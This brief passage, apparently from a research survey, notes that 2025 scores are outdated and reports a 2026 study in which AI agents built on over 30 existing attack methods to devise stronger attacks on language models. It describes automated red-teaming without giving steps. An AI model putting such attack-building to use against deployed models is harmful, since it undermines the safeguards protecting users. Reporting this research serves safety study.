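The scores in the table are from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents, given more than 30 existing attack methods to build on, devised attacks stronger than any of those methods. These attacks targeted language models, not image classifiers.
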